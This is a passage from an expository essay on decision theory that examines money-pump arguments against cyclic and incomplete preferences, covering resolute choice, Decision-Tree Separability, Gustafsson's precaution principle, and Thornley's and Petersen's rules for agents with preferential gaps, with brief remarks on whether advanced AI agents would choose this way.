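Dougherty tried to build a money pump that doesn't rely on backward induction. Jones owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream, and her preferences among the flavors are cyclic. A vendor offers her strawberry for vanilla plus a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Whatever she does about the other two offers, accepting an offer swaps a pint for one she prefers. So she accepts all three and ends up with the same ice cream and less money. Dougherty admits that this works only if her ranking of flavors doesn't depend on how much of each she has, and only if none of her choices affects the others. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz doubt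 that she can count on the second condition, since a choice she makes now may damage her rationality later.

### Four ways to choose through a tree

Backward induction is only one way of getting through a series of choices. Decision theorists distinguish four:

- A myopic agent treats each choice as if it were the only one it would ever make.
- A naive agent looks at the outcomes of all the plans still open to it, picks an acceptable one and takes the next step toward it, without asking whether it will later change course.
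- A sophisticated agent uses backward induction.
- A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and keeps to it, even where it would otherwise have chosen differently.

Naive and resolute agents have to choose from the whole list of outcomes. If an option is acceptable only when the agent prefers nothing else on the list to it, then the academic, whose preferences form a cycle, can accept none of A, A−, B and C. Gustafsson therefore uses a weaker rule, the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which excludes an option only if another available option beats both it and everything it beats. A− beats only B, and A beats both A− and B, so the rule excludes A− but allows A, B and C. With this rule, the four agents end up as follows.

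| Way of choosing | Three-offer pump | Persistent pump | Upfront pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | A− | A− | C |
| Naive | A, C or A− | B, C or A− | B or C |
| Sophisticated | C | A− | A− |
| Resolute | A, B or C | A, B or C | A, B or C |

Only the sophisticated agent loses money in the Upfront pump. A myopic academic sees no point in paying $20 for a job he already has, so he refuses, turns down B because he prefers A, and then takes C. A naive academic also refuses to pay, because he thinks he can still get A, B or C. At node 3 he will take C even if he had meant to keep A, but he pays nothing to do so. So agents with cyclic preferences lose money in this tree only under a particular view of how a rational agent chooses. Myopic and naive agents ignore information they have about their own future choices, so few people would consider them models of rationality. The resolute agent is harder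 to dismiss, because it looks ahead and pays in none of the three trees.

A resolute agent needs an acceptable outcome to aim at. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if at least one of its members is worth choosing from the full set, and vicious if none is. A resolute agent facing a vicious cycle has no plan worth adopting.

In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy discusses a 2013 argument by Gustafsson that treats every preference cycle as vicious. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then whichever they choose when offered all three, they like another available option more. Gustafsson concludes that their preferences are defective even if nobody ever offers them a trade. Levy replies that preferences between pairs need not settle a choice among three. His example, borrowed from the philosopher John Broome, is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering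 to staying at home, because staying at home when he could be climbing would seem cowardly. But he prefers staying at home to Rome. Offered all three, Maurice can happily go to Rome, which would seem cultured rather than cowardly.

### What Decision-Tree Separability assumes

The academic pays in the Upfront pump because he predicts that he would take C at node 3. If he were going to keep A there, he would refuse at node 2, since refusing would lead to A, which he prefers to B. Refusing at node 1 would then lead to A as well, so he would never pay.

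The prediction rests on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at a node does not depend on any part of the tree that the agent cannot reach from that node. At node 3 the academic can reach only A and C. He has turned down A− and B, and may have planned all along to keep A, but none of this is supposed to matter. He should choose as he would if the dean had offered him C for A with no earlier offers. The prediction that he would take B at node 2 relies on the principle in the same way. At node 1 the principle rules nothing out of consideration, because the academic can still reach every part of the tree.

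The usual argument for it is the same as the argument for ignoring sunk costs. Suppose the academic has reached node 3 of the three-offer pump, where he can keep B or pay $20 to get A back (A−). A colleague has B as her first contract and gets the same offer. If both care only about salary and prestige, they face the same two futures. He could have had A for free an hour ago, but he can't recover that chance by turning down A− now.

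Against this, the philosopher Edward McClennen argues in *Rethinking rational cooperation* that rational agents can coordinate with their own future selves by following plans they have deliberately adopted. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he defends such plans on the ground that coordination over time saves scarce resources, which the agent values both when it plans and when it acts. In the Upfront pump, coordination would save the academic $20. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) compares the agent's successive selves to players in a game. Backward induction is the solution if they don't cooperate, and any cooperation among them violates separability. The main practical doubt about resolute choice, according to the same paper, is whether anyone can carry it out.

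The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, although she was indifferent before. If the toss no longer counted, she would have a reason to toss again.

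Gustafsson agrees that the mother is rational but denies that she is responding to a part of the decision tree she can no longer reach. She cares about fairness, so "Abigail gets the treat fairly" and "Abigail gets it unfairly" are different outcomes, and they still differ when she hands over the treat. This reply saves the principle, but an agent with cyclic preferences could try the same reply. The academic might say that "A− when I could have kept A" is a different outcome from plain A−, and worse.

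Such redescriptions need a limit, because without one nobody could violate the ban on cyclic preferences. Maurice's cycle disappears if staying at home instead of climbing and staying at home instead of visiting Rome count as different outcomes, and similar distinctions could remove any other cycle. Gustafsson counts two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He accepts the mother's distinction but not the academic's, so he has to show that it is irrational to mind having missed a free A.

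Another common complaint, that separability assumes agents without memory, is not strictly true. Under separability, an agent can remember everything and use its memories as evidence about what will happen next, but a lost option cannot make a remaining one more or less rational. In these trees, though, the agent already knows what will happen next, so its memories make no difference to what it should do, and the effect is much the same as forgetting.

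### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson finds six accounts of how a resolute agent manages to keep to its plan, and rejects them all as answers to money-pump arguments.

The simplest is that the agent acts against its preferences. At node 3 of the Upfront pump, the academic still prefers C but keeps A because that was the plan. Gustafsson objects that the academic's preferences already take in everything he cares about, so choosing against them is irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier's reply is that keeping A is worse than taking C but better than A−, which the academic would have got if he couldn't stick to plans. Gustafsson answers that A− is no longer available at node 3, where giving up the plan would get the academic something he likes better. Both comparisons are accurate. The disagreement is again about separability, since Gauthier judges the choice by the plan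 it belongs to rather than, as Gustafsson does, by the options available at the time.

Perhaps adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences, so that the academic actually prefers A at node 3. Rabinowicz attributes a view like this to McClennen. Gustafsson thinks such a change would vindicate the money-pump argument, which is meant to show that an agent must give up its cyclic preferences to avoid a loss. This is convincing if the change is permanent. But if the change lasts only as long as the plan, the agent could start its next decision problem with the same cyclic preferences and again avoid a loss.

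On another account, adopting the plan makes the agent unable to deviate. Gustafsson finds this hard to believe, since people can break their plans. He also argues that binding oneself is an extra move. Odysseus could sail past the Sirens tied to the mast or untied, and a decision tree that shows only one of these options describes a different problem. The original money pump has no such move, and an exploiter could add one at a price too high to be worth paying. Gustafsson makes the same objection to agents that revise their preferences. Rabinowicz had already rejected a similar objection to resolute choice in general. A resolute agent "is not a robot", he wrote, and can still accept each new offer. Carrying out a plan therefore takes a series of decisions, all of which are already in the tree. His reply defends only agents that can deviate from their plans but don't.

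The agent might instead care about being steadfast. Some writers describe this as a second-order preference, meaning a preference about which other preferences to act on. Gustafsson replies that anything the agent cares about belongs in its ordinary preferences and in the description of the outcomes. At node 3 the academic would then be choosing between "A, having kept to the plan" and "C, having broken it", and could prefer A without acting against any preference. Gustafsson objects that merely having made a plan gives the academic no reason to value keeping it.

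He argues separately that an agent that simply hates being money-pumped still has no reason to refuse to pay at node 1, even though no cost is sunk yet. Once it has refused, nobody can pump it, so its hatred has no effect at nodes 2 and 3. It would take C at node 3 and therefore B at node 2. At node 1 it knows that refusing will get it B, so it has no reason to resent the payment as a loss of A, which it was never going to keep.

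This argument is ingenious, but like the one about steadfastness, it depends on a claim about what people may rationally care about. Such a claim is not part of expected utility theory, and Gustafsson acknowledges that he departs from a purely formal approach. Many people value keeping their word to themselves, and a reader who sees nothing irrational in that will not think money pumps force them to give up cyclic preferences.

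On the last and more modest account, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This rule doesn't help the academic, who prefers C at node 3, but it can protect an agent with preferential gaps, which may have no preference either way when the time comes.

Rabinowicz defends a position in between. His "wise" chooser considers only the plans it expects to carry out if it adopts them, and picks the best of those. An agent with strong self-control has more plans to choose from, and one with no self-control chooses much as a sophisticated agent does. Rabinowicz concludes that resoluteness is useful but that rationality doesn't require it. Gustafsson needs rationality to forbid resoluteness, because if the academic may rationally be resolute, he may rationally refuse the dean's first offer, and the Upfront pump no longer forces him to pay.

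### Exploitable, irrational, or neither

Rabinowicz also doubts that a sure loss proves irrationality, even for agents who use backward induction. Suppose someone has good reason to think that she will be brainwashed into doubting some claim H. She now thinks that if her probability for H drops to ½, H will still be ¾ likely. A bookmaker sells her two bets. The first costs 1 and pays 5 if her probability drops to ½, which she considers 20% likely. The second costs 15 and pays 20 if H is true, with a refund if the drop never happens. She now considers both bets fair. If the drop occurs, she gains 4 on the first bet, but she will then think the second is worth only 10 and will sell it back at that price, losing 5. If it doesn't occur, she loses 1 on the first bet and gets a refund on the second. Either way, she loses 1 overall.

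She can foresee all this, but if the bookmaker will make the last offer whatever she does now, and adds a small bonus to each bet, backward induction leads her to take them all. She then loses even though her beliefs are reasonable. Rabinowicz admits that the parallel is imperfect, because she expects her judgment to get worse and the academic doesn't. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz left open whether their pump shows that cyclic preferences are irrational.

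For predictions about AI, the more important question is whether agents will in fact choose as the pump requires. The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a rule he calls self-regulation, under which the agent avoids, where possible, any option that might lead by rationally permitted steps to an outcome it would not have picked from the full list. In the Upfront pump, such an agent refuses to pay. Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction still shows the refusal to be irrational. He reports Ahmed's response that the agent nevertheless keeps its money, and calls it irrelevant. It is irrelevant to his question about rationality, but it matters to anyone who predicts that advanced AI systems will lose their cyclic preferences because such preferences are costly.

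Thornley made a similar point in the comments under his post, after Gustafsson objected that he was giving up separability. Thornley replied that he only had to give up a different principle, which he called Decision-Tree Separability*. On this principle, the dispositions of sufficiently advanced artificial agents to choose at a node will not depend on parts of the tree they can no longer reach. Gustafsson answered that his objection was about reasons, not poor memory. An agent at a later node, he said, has no reason to rule out an option because of something it could have had earlier, and he didn't see why artificial agents should differ from others in this. Thornley was willing to grant the point about reasons. He needed only the claim that advanced agents might rule out such options anyway, which he thought plausible because most humans already let the past affect their choices and an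 AI could keep better track of its past. A programmer could write an agent that checks each new option against a list of those it has refused, so Decision-Tree Separability* is not true of every possible agent. A defender would need evidence that it holds for the agents developers build.

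## Can an agent that cannot compare some options be exploited?

The Upfront pump works because the academic strictly prefers C to A at the last node, so the dean can predict that he will take C. An agent with a preferential gap there has no such preference, which makes a money pump against it harder to build. Whether one can be built also matters for transitivity, independence and continuity, because Gustafsson's arguments for them use completeness as a premise. If an agent may rationally leave some options unranked, those arguments don't apply to it.

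Gustafsson (2016) argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete, but still works if rationality requires a complete ranking and allows it to be indeterminate which ranking the agent has. His example is a choice between a career as a clarinettist and a career in law. Putting numbers on that choice lets us check each step of the arguments about completeness.

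### A clarinettist with two scores

Suppose a clarinettist with a law degree scores every job on two scales, music and money. She prefers one job to another if and only if it scores higher on both, and she is indifferent only between jobs with identical scores. Job A is in an orchestra and job B is at a law firm. A recruiter arranges swaps for a fee, which she pays partly in cash and partly in free clarinet lessons, so each fee lowers both scores by one point.

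| Option | Music | Money |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| A− (A minus one fee) | 9 | 1 |
| A−− (A minus two fees) | 8 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 10 |
| B− (B minus one fee) | 1 | 9 |

She prefers A to A−, A− to A−−, and B to B−, because each fee lowers both scores. She has a preferential gap between every version of A and every version of B, because no job of one kind is higher on both scales than a job of the other kind. All three versions of A score at least 8 for music and at most 2 for money, while both versions of B score at most 2 for music and at least 9 for money. The gap between A and B is wide enough that she prefers B only once the fees on A reach nine points, which leaves A at (1, −7).

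The fee has to lower both scores because of the way she compares jobs. If it cost her only money, A would drop from (10, 2) to (10, 1), and she would have no preference between A with the fee and A without it.

According to *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025), arguments that use such small changes to show that preferences are incomplete need not reveal a problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the underlying preference relation is complete. The clarinettist's case fits this claim. If she were indifferent between A and B, and between B and A−, she would violate transitivity, since she prefers A to A−. If she instead cannot compare B with either A or A−, her preferences are transitive. Offered all three, she can reasonably choose A or B, because she prefers none of the three to either of them.

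### The Single-Souring Money Pump

The simplest pump against her has two nodes. Thornley traces it to the philosopher Ruth Chang, and Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump.

```
Node 1: keep A, or move on
 ├─ keep    → ends with A
 └─ move on → Node 2: take A− or B
               ├─ take A− → ends with A−
               └─ take B  → ends with B
```

At node 2 she has no preference between A− and B, so neither choice seems irrational. Moving on at node 1 doesn't seem irrational either, because it could get her B, and she doesn't prefer A to B. But if she moves on and then takes A−, she has paid a fee for a job she could have kept for nothing, even though she knew the whole tree beforehand.

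She could keep A at node 1 or take B at node 2 without being irrational, so this money pump is non-forcing. In a forcing money pump, rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. If she takes B, the recruiter has only swapped one job for another and earns no fee.

In a variant, the Dual-Souring Money Pump, she first chooses between two menus, one offering A or B− and the other offering A− or B. Whichever menu she picks, she may end up with a soured version of a job on the other menu without having made an obviously irrational choice. But she may equally well take A from the first menu or B from the second and lose nothing.

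### Thornley's policy

To rule out even a chance of such a loss, Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option if it strictly prefers something it has already turned down. In the Single-Souring pump, the clarinettist turns down A by moving on to node 2. The policy excludes A− there because it is lower than A on both scales, so she takes B. This choice doesn't go against her preferences, since she did not prefer A− to B.

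This is a modest form of resolute choice, because it determines her choice only where her preferences permit either option.

Thornley offers a proof that the policy never requires an agent to act against a preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades are coming, and that it can predict its later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and now faces a choice between X and Y. It prefers X to Y, but the policy excludes X, so it has to take Y. The policy excludes X only if the agent prefers A to X, and by transitivity it then prefers A to Y as well. Since the agent prefers A to both X and Y and can predict its later choices, it would have kept A and never faced this choice.

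The proof generalizes easily to larger trees, as Thornley says, but the agent has to take all its refusals into account when it looks ahead. Suppose the clarinettist can keep A or move on, then take B or move on, and finally must take A− or B−. At the second node she might reason that moving on is fine because she does not prefer B to A−. But at the last node the policy rules out both options, A− because she turned down A and B− because she turned down B.

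The clarinettist can avoid the trap by choosing an outcome to aim for at the start. In any finite tree, an agent with transitive strict preferences can find an outcome to which it prefers no other outcome in the tree. If the agent makes every move in the tree, it can aim for that outcome. The policy never excludes the chosen outcome, because the agent prefers nothing it has turned down to that outcome. The agent also never acts against a preference, because it prefers nothing still on offer to that outcome. In the trap, A and B both qualify, and the clarinettist takes the one she chose when it is offered.

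On these grounds, Thornley concludes that the policy makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness. As the agent turns down more options, the policy also settles some choices that the agent's preferences left open. Whether this makes its preferences complete in practice is a separate question.

### A principle of precaution

Gustafsson accepts that the clarinettist can escape the Single-Souring pump, but he thinks a rational agent must escape it at node 1, by keeping A. If she ended up with A−, he argues, she would have reason to regret only her first choice, because there she turned down A, which she prefers to A−. The option she turned down in her second choice was B, which she does not prefer to A−.

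Gustafsson considers an argument that the mistake occurs at node 2 instead. If the clarinettist assumes that moving on was rational, she must now take B, because taking A− would make her earlier choice a blunder. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction and use it to predict what other players will do. Gustafsson objects that the clarinettist has nothing left to predict at node 2. She can no longer keep A, and he sees no reason why she should care whether her earlier choice was rational.

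He generalizes the verdict on node 1 into a principle, Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Suppose an agent can take X or move on to a second choice, between a souring X− and some other option Y. Under the principle, if the agent prefers X to X−, does not prefer Y to X−, and knows what it is facing, it is rationally required to take X.

Gustafsson derives the principle from four others. The first is Decision-Tree Separability. The second, the Irrationality of Single Sourings, is that turning down X and then taking X− in a tree like this is an irrational sequence of choices. Under the third, the Principle of Rational Decomposition, an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice unless the agent's beliefs or preferences are irrational. Under the fourth, the Principle of Future-Choice Independence, whether a choice, belief or preference is rational now does not depend on what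 the agent will in fact choose later, though it may depend on what the agent expects to choose.

Applied to the clarinettist, the derivation is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that she moves on at node 1 and that none of her choices, beliefs or preferences is irrational.
2. Consider what would follow if she took A− at node 2. The sequence would be irrational, by the Irrationality of Single Sourings. Her beliefs and preferences would still be blameless, by Future-Choice Independence.
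3. So one of her two choices would be irrational, by Rational Decomposition.
4. It could not be the second. By Decision-Tree Separability, she should treat node 2 as a simple choice between A− and B, and she has no preference between them.
5. So it would be the first. But by Future-Choice Independence, the first choice cannot be irrational if she later takes A− and rational if she later takes B. It is therefore irrational whatever she does at node 2, which contradicts the supposition.

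The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion is odd. If the recruiter offers her B for A, she is allowed to accept. If he offers her A, A− and B all at once, she is allowed to take B. But if she has to give up A before she can choose between A− and B, she is not allowed to do so to get B, even though nobody can make her take A−.

Gustafsson also gives a more informal argument, which he considers slightly less conclusive. He says that moving on has a possible downside, because A− is worse than A, and no possible upside, because she prefers neither A− nor B to A. But in this argument an outcome is an upside only if she strictly prefers it to A. Moving on could raise her money score from 2 to 10, and that gain is the reason she has a gap between A and B.

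Gustafsson also considers an agent that is certain it will follow a tie-breaking rule, such as "take B", and so doesn't seem to need any precaution. He answers that his derivation assumes nothing about what the agent believes, so its premises should be just as plausible when the agent is certain of taking B. In his view, the objection seems strong only because people assume it would be irrational to break the tie-breaking rule at node 2, which Decision-Tree Separability rules out. Certainty indeed makes no difference to the derivation, but that is also a reason to doubt the premises, since together they imply that an agent must not go and get B because of a risk it knows it won't run.

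Rabinowicz has attacked the Principle of Rational Decomposition with a counterexample, which Gustafsson reports. It treats an agent with gaps as undecided between several complete rankings. The clarinettist fits this description, since her options rank B, A, A− by money alone and A, A−, B by music alone. Moving on toward B makes sense by the money ranking, and taking A− over B makes sense by the music ranking. But both rankings put A above A−, so the two choices are irrational together although neither is irrational alone.

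Gustafsson first replies that the agent in this example is choosing myopically. Rabinowicz suggested repairing the example by having the agent confidently but wrongly expect to take B at node 2. Gustafsson's main answer is that people make each choice at a particular time, so if no single choice is irrational, the ban on the sequence never steers the agent away from completing it. Thornley's policy suggests that a rule about sequences can guide a choice at a particular moment, because at node 2 the clarinettist can remember turning down A and avoid A− for that reason. Gustafsson would say that the rule then makes taking A− at node 2 irrational, which is compatible with Rational Decomposition. But the rule conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, so he would have to defend that principle instead.

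### The Precaution Money Pump

Under Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, the clarinettist keeps A, so the Single-Souring pump does not exploit her. Gustafsson then builds a decision tree in which the same precaution leads her to pay a fee.

```
Node 1: pay one fee to end the offers, or refuse
 ├─ pay    → ends with A−
 └─ refuse → Node 2: pay two fees to end the offers, or refuse
              ├─ pay    → ends with A−−
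              └─ refuse → Node 3: trade A for B, or refuse
                           ├─ trade  → ends with B
                           └─ refuse → Node 4: keep A, or trade it for B−

├─ keep  → ends with A

└─ trade → ends with B−
```

She starts with A and can keep it by refusing everything. Working backwards, Gustafsson argues that she won't:

- At node 4 she has a gap between A, at (10, 2), and B−, at (1, 9). Neither choice is irrational, so she might make either.
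- At node 3 she can take B or move on to a choice between A and B−. Since B− is a souring of B and she does not prefer A to B−, the precaution principle requires her to take B.
- At node 2 she is therefore choosing between A−−, at (8, 0), and B, at (2, 10). This is another gap, so she might take either.
- At node 1 she can take A− or move on to what is in effect a choice between A−− and B. Since A−− is a souring of A− and she does not prefer B to A−−, the precaution principle requires her to take A−.

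So she pays a fee at node 1 for a job she could have kept for free. She has no rational alternative at that node, which makes this pump forcing.

The recruiter could charge her more. If he asked for six points on each scale at node 1 and seven at node 2, the two soured jobs would score (4, −4) and (3, −5). Both still beat B on music, so the gaps remain and she must pay. Gustafsson adds that repeating the scheme with gradually smaller payments would make an agent pay a large sum at the start to be left alone.

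The Precaution pump is not BI-terminating, because backward induction allows the clarinettist to refuse at node 2 and carry on. Even so, Gustafsson's argument requires no more self-trust of her than the Upfront pump required of the academic. Suppose first that she could reach node 4 without a mistake. She might then rationally choose either option there, so refusing B at node 3 would be irrational, which contradicts the supposition. Suppose instead that she could reach node 3 without a mistake. She would take B there, so she might rationally choose either option at node 2. Refusing at node 1 would then be irrational, which again contradicts the supposition. The remaining possibility is that she could reach node 2 without a mistake but not node 3. Refusing at node 2 would then be irrational, so she would take A−−. At node 1 she would therefore be choosing between A− and A−−, and since she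 prefers A−, refusing there would be irrational too. She therefore has to pay.

Thornley's policy blocks this argument at node 4. By then the clarinettist has turned down B, which she prefers to B−, so the policy rules out B− and she keeps A. At node 3 she can therefore have either B or A without paying. At node 2 the policy rules out A−−, because she has already turned down A−. So refusing at node 1 leads to A or B.

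Even Gustafsson's informal argument for caution now supports refusing. He develops it into a rule he calls precautionary backward induction, which compares the possible results of two options, counting only later choices that are not irrational. The rule forbids the first option if one of its possible results is worse than some possible result of the second, and no possible result of the second is worse than any possible result of the first. If she counts only the later choices that her policy allows, refusing at node 1 can lead to A, which is better than A−, or to B, which is not worse than A−. The rule therefore forbids paying. Caution makes her pay only if she must also treat B− as possible at node 4, after turning down B.

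### The ten premises

The full argument rests on ten premises, from which Gustafsson derives the precaution principle. He notes that one could instead assume the principle and drop the three premises used only to derive it: the Irrationality of Single Sourings, Future-Choice Independence and Rational Decomposition.

| Premise | In words | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-Tree Separability | What is rational at a node does not depend on parts of the tree the agent can no longer reach | Defenders of resolute choice; Thornley denies that it must describe how artificial agents behave |
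| Backward induction | At nodes it can reach without a mistake, the agent predicts its later choices and acts on the predictions | Defenders of resolute choice |
| Principle of Rational Decomposition | An irrational sequence contains an irrational choice, if beliefs and preferences are in order | Rabinowicz |
| Principle of Future-Choice Independence | What the agent will in fact choose later does not affect what is rational now | Gustafsson himself, in 2016 |
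| Irrationality of Single Sourings | It is irrational to pass up X and then take X− | – |
| Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity | If a gap survives a souring of one option, it survives some souring of the other | The clarinettist's own rule breaks it when scores tie |
| Weak Insensitivity to Souring | A gap survives some souring of at least one option | Nobody, since it is a stipulation about what to call a gap |
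| Principle of Unexploitability | A rational agent does not knowingly pay for what it could have kept for free | – |
| Principle of Preferential Invulnerability | Preferences that force an otherwise rational agent into such a loss are irrational | Rabinowicz doubts that a sure loss proves irrationality |
| Possibility of the pump | An agent with these preferences could face this tree | – |

The symmetry premise implies that B has a soured version, B−, that the clarinettist still can't rank against A. Gustafsson defends the premise by arguing that a gap reflects some perplexity about how two options compare, and that this perplexity should be symmetrical. A possible exception is an agent that cannot compare existing with never existing, because never existing may have no soured version. He excludes this case by restricting the theory to outcomes the agent could face in some decision problem.

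The clarinettist provides another exception. She has no preference between A, at (10, 2), and a dull office job at (2, 2), because they tie on money. The gap remains if a fee lowers A to (9, 1). But any fee on the office job, however small, puts it below A on both scales, and then she prefers A. This exception arises from her rule for ties, and it disappears if she also prefers a job that is higher on one scale and equal on the other. In any case, the premise holds for A and B, and the pump needs only one suitable pair.

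Gustafsson changed his mind about Future-Choice Independence. In 2016 he held that moving on in the Single-Souring pump would be irrational if the agent went on to take A−, but permissible if it went on to take B. On that view the clarinettist can move on and take B without acting irrationally, so the precaution principle doesn't follow. He rejects the view in the 2022 book because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on future events. He later added a behavioural money-pump argument for completeness, which *Theory and Decision* published in 2025.

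The derivation also depends on what would be true if the clarinettist took A− at node 2, when in fact she takes B. It assumes that her beliefs and preferences up to that moment would be the same in both cases, which Gustafsson mentions only in a footnote and calls the Fixity of the Macro Past. Hardly anyone would object to this assumption in a case like hers, but a complete statement of the argument would have to include it as a premise.

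The argument depends mostly on Decision-Tree Separability. It uses this assumption at node 2 of the Single-Souring pump, to conclude that the second choice is permissible, and again at node 4 of the Precaution pump, to conclude that B− is still permissible. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a LessWrong post, objects to the same assumption in Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences. The objection is stronger here, since when the clarinettist avoids B− because she turned down B, she gives up nothing she prefers to what she keeps. In the cyclic case, an academic who keeps A because of what he turned down earlier gives up C, which he prefers.

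Gustafsson can reply, as he did to Thornley, that her earlier refusals give her no reason at node 4 to favor A over B−. But to avoid the loss, she only has to choose A reliably and know that she will. His ten premises may show that she is irrational to refuse the recruiter's first offer, but they don't show that she will lose anything by refusing it.

Someone who keeps Decision-Tree Separability can still resist the argument, but gets less protection. They can hold, as Rabinowicz does, that a sequence of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. The precaution principle then no longer follows, and the clarinettist may refuse the recruiter's first offer. But she may also refuse B at node 3 and then take B− at node 4, because neither choice is irrational on its own. No one can force her to pay, but she may still end up paying. Under Thornley's policy, she would never take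 B− after refusing B.

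## Does avoiding exploitation make incomplete preferences complete in practice?

Thornley's policy protects the clarinettist from exploitation by settling choices that her preferences leave open, such as the one between A− and B. If she turned down enough options, she might come to choose reliably from every pair, and an observer could no longer distinguish her from an agent with complete preferences. Anyone who expects advanced AI systems to maximize expected utility could then drop the claim that incomplete preferences lead to losses, and argue instead that agents who avoid such losses end up acting as if their preferences were complete.

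### Choosing from a list with gaps

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposed a rule much like Thornley's and proved several theorems about it. Most of them don't require transitive preferences. They require a weaker condition due to the economist Kotaro Suzumura, which forbids a chain of weak preferences from closing with a strict one:

If X₁ ≿ X₂ ≿ … ≿ Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.

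The academic with cyclic preferences violates Suzumura consistency. *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley 2015) describes a teacher whose rankings satisfy it but aren't transitive. The teacher knows only a range for each student's scores, and counts one student as better in a subject only if the two ranges don't overlap.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
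| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher ranks Ann above Bob because she is better at maths and not clearly worse at English. Bob and Carol are each better at one subject, so the teacher ranks them equal. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol. Suzumura consistency only forbids ranking Carol equal to Ann or above her. Suzumura proved that preferences meet his condition if and only if they can be extended to a complete and transitive ranking that keeps every existing preference and indifference.

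Bradley's rule for choosing with such preferences is strong maximality. The agent first eliminates every option that it ranks strictly below another available option. It then eliminates every option it considers equal to an eliminated one, and repeats this second step until nothing changes. If the teacher has one prize to give, the rule eliminates Bob because the teacher strictly prefers Ann to him, then Carol because the teacher considers her equal to Bob, so Ann wins. Bradley proved that with finitely many alternatives, the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent. If the preferences are transitive, the second step eliminates nothing further.

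### Petersen's theorems

Dynamic Strong Maximality, Petersen's version for decision trees, permits a plan at a node if it is strongly maximal among the plans still available there and no other such plan was a better choice earlier. At node 2 of the Single-Souring pump, taking A− and taking B are both strongly maximal. But while A was still available, B was acceptable and A− was not, so the clarinettist has to take B. The rule differs from Thornley's policy if she blunders by turning down both A and B, leaving only A− and B−. His policy excludes both, while Petersen's rule allows either, since neither was ever a better choice than the other.

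He calls an agent unexploitable if nobody can force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it also avoids the sure losses and missed gains that its preferences permit but do not require. His first six propositions concern agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences.

| Proposition | Agent | Chance events in the tree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic, strong maximality | None | Nobody can force it into a sure loss |
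| 2 | Naive, dynamic rule | None | Its plans stay consistent over time, and it ends with an outcome that is strongly maximal in the whole tree |
| 3 | Naive, dynamic rule | Yes, if their probabilities don't depend on the agent's later plans | Its plans stay consistent over time |
| 4 | Sophisticated, strong maximality | None | No guarantee that it is opportunistic |
| 5 | Sophisticated, dynamic rule | None | It ends with an outcome that is strongly maximal in the whole tree |
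| 6 | Sophisticated, dynamic rule | Yes, without that restriction | Its plans stay consistent over time |

"Consistent over time" means that a plan the agent accepts now will still be acceptable later, and that any continuation it accepts later was part of a plan it would have accepted before.

The proof for naive agents is short when there are no chance events. Let M be the set of outcomes that are strongly maximal among all those in the tree. M is not empty, by Bradley's theorem.

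1. At the start, the agent picks some outcome m in M and takes a step toward it.
2. At the next node it can still reach m, and it can reach nothing that it couldn't reach before. Shortening a list never disqualifies an option that remains on it, because anything that would strike it off the short list was also on the long one. So m is still strongly maximal, and so is every other member of M within reach.
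3. Outcomes outside M were unacceptable at the start, when m was acceptable. The comparison with earlier choices therefore excludes them, and the agent may aim only for what is left of M.
4. The same reasoning applies at every later node, so the agent finishes with a member of M.

The agent strictly prefers nothing in the tree to a member of M, so it has neither taken a loss nor missed a gain.

Sophisticated agents are harder to handle because backward induction gives no answer when the agent has no preference at a later node. Petersen borrows a remedy from Rabinowicz, in which the agent works out what would follow from each tied choice separately and picks the best result. This isn't enough by itself. If the teacher can give the prize to Carol now or wait and choose between Ann and Bob, the teacher predicts by backward induction that Ann would beat Bob. The teacher therefore compares Carol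 only with Ann, finds a gap, and may give the prize to Carol, even though Carol would have been ruled out if all three names had been on the list. The dynamic rule fixes this by referring back to the full list.

When a decision problem includes chance events, the agent needs preferences over gambles. Petersen takes these from another theorem of Bradley's, which represents an agent with preference gaps by a set of utility functions. The agent weakly prefers one gamble to another if and only if every function in the set gives the first at least as high an expected value as the second. (Bradley lets the probabilities vary too, but Petersen keeps them fixed.) Petersen also assumes that preferences among plans don't change from node to node. So Propositions 3 and 6 cover agents that would maximize expected utility if they had no gaps, but not agents that violate independence. Proposition 6 does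 cover problems in which someone predicts the agent's plan and acts on the prediction.

Within those limits, the theorems prove that agents with preferential gaps can avoid dominated strategies in every finite tree, so avoiding such strategies does not logically require complete preferences. No coherence theorem in the strict sense can hold for these agents unless it adds a premise about how they choose.

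### Trading vetoes

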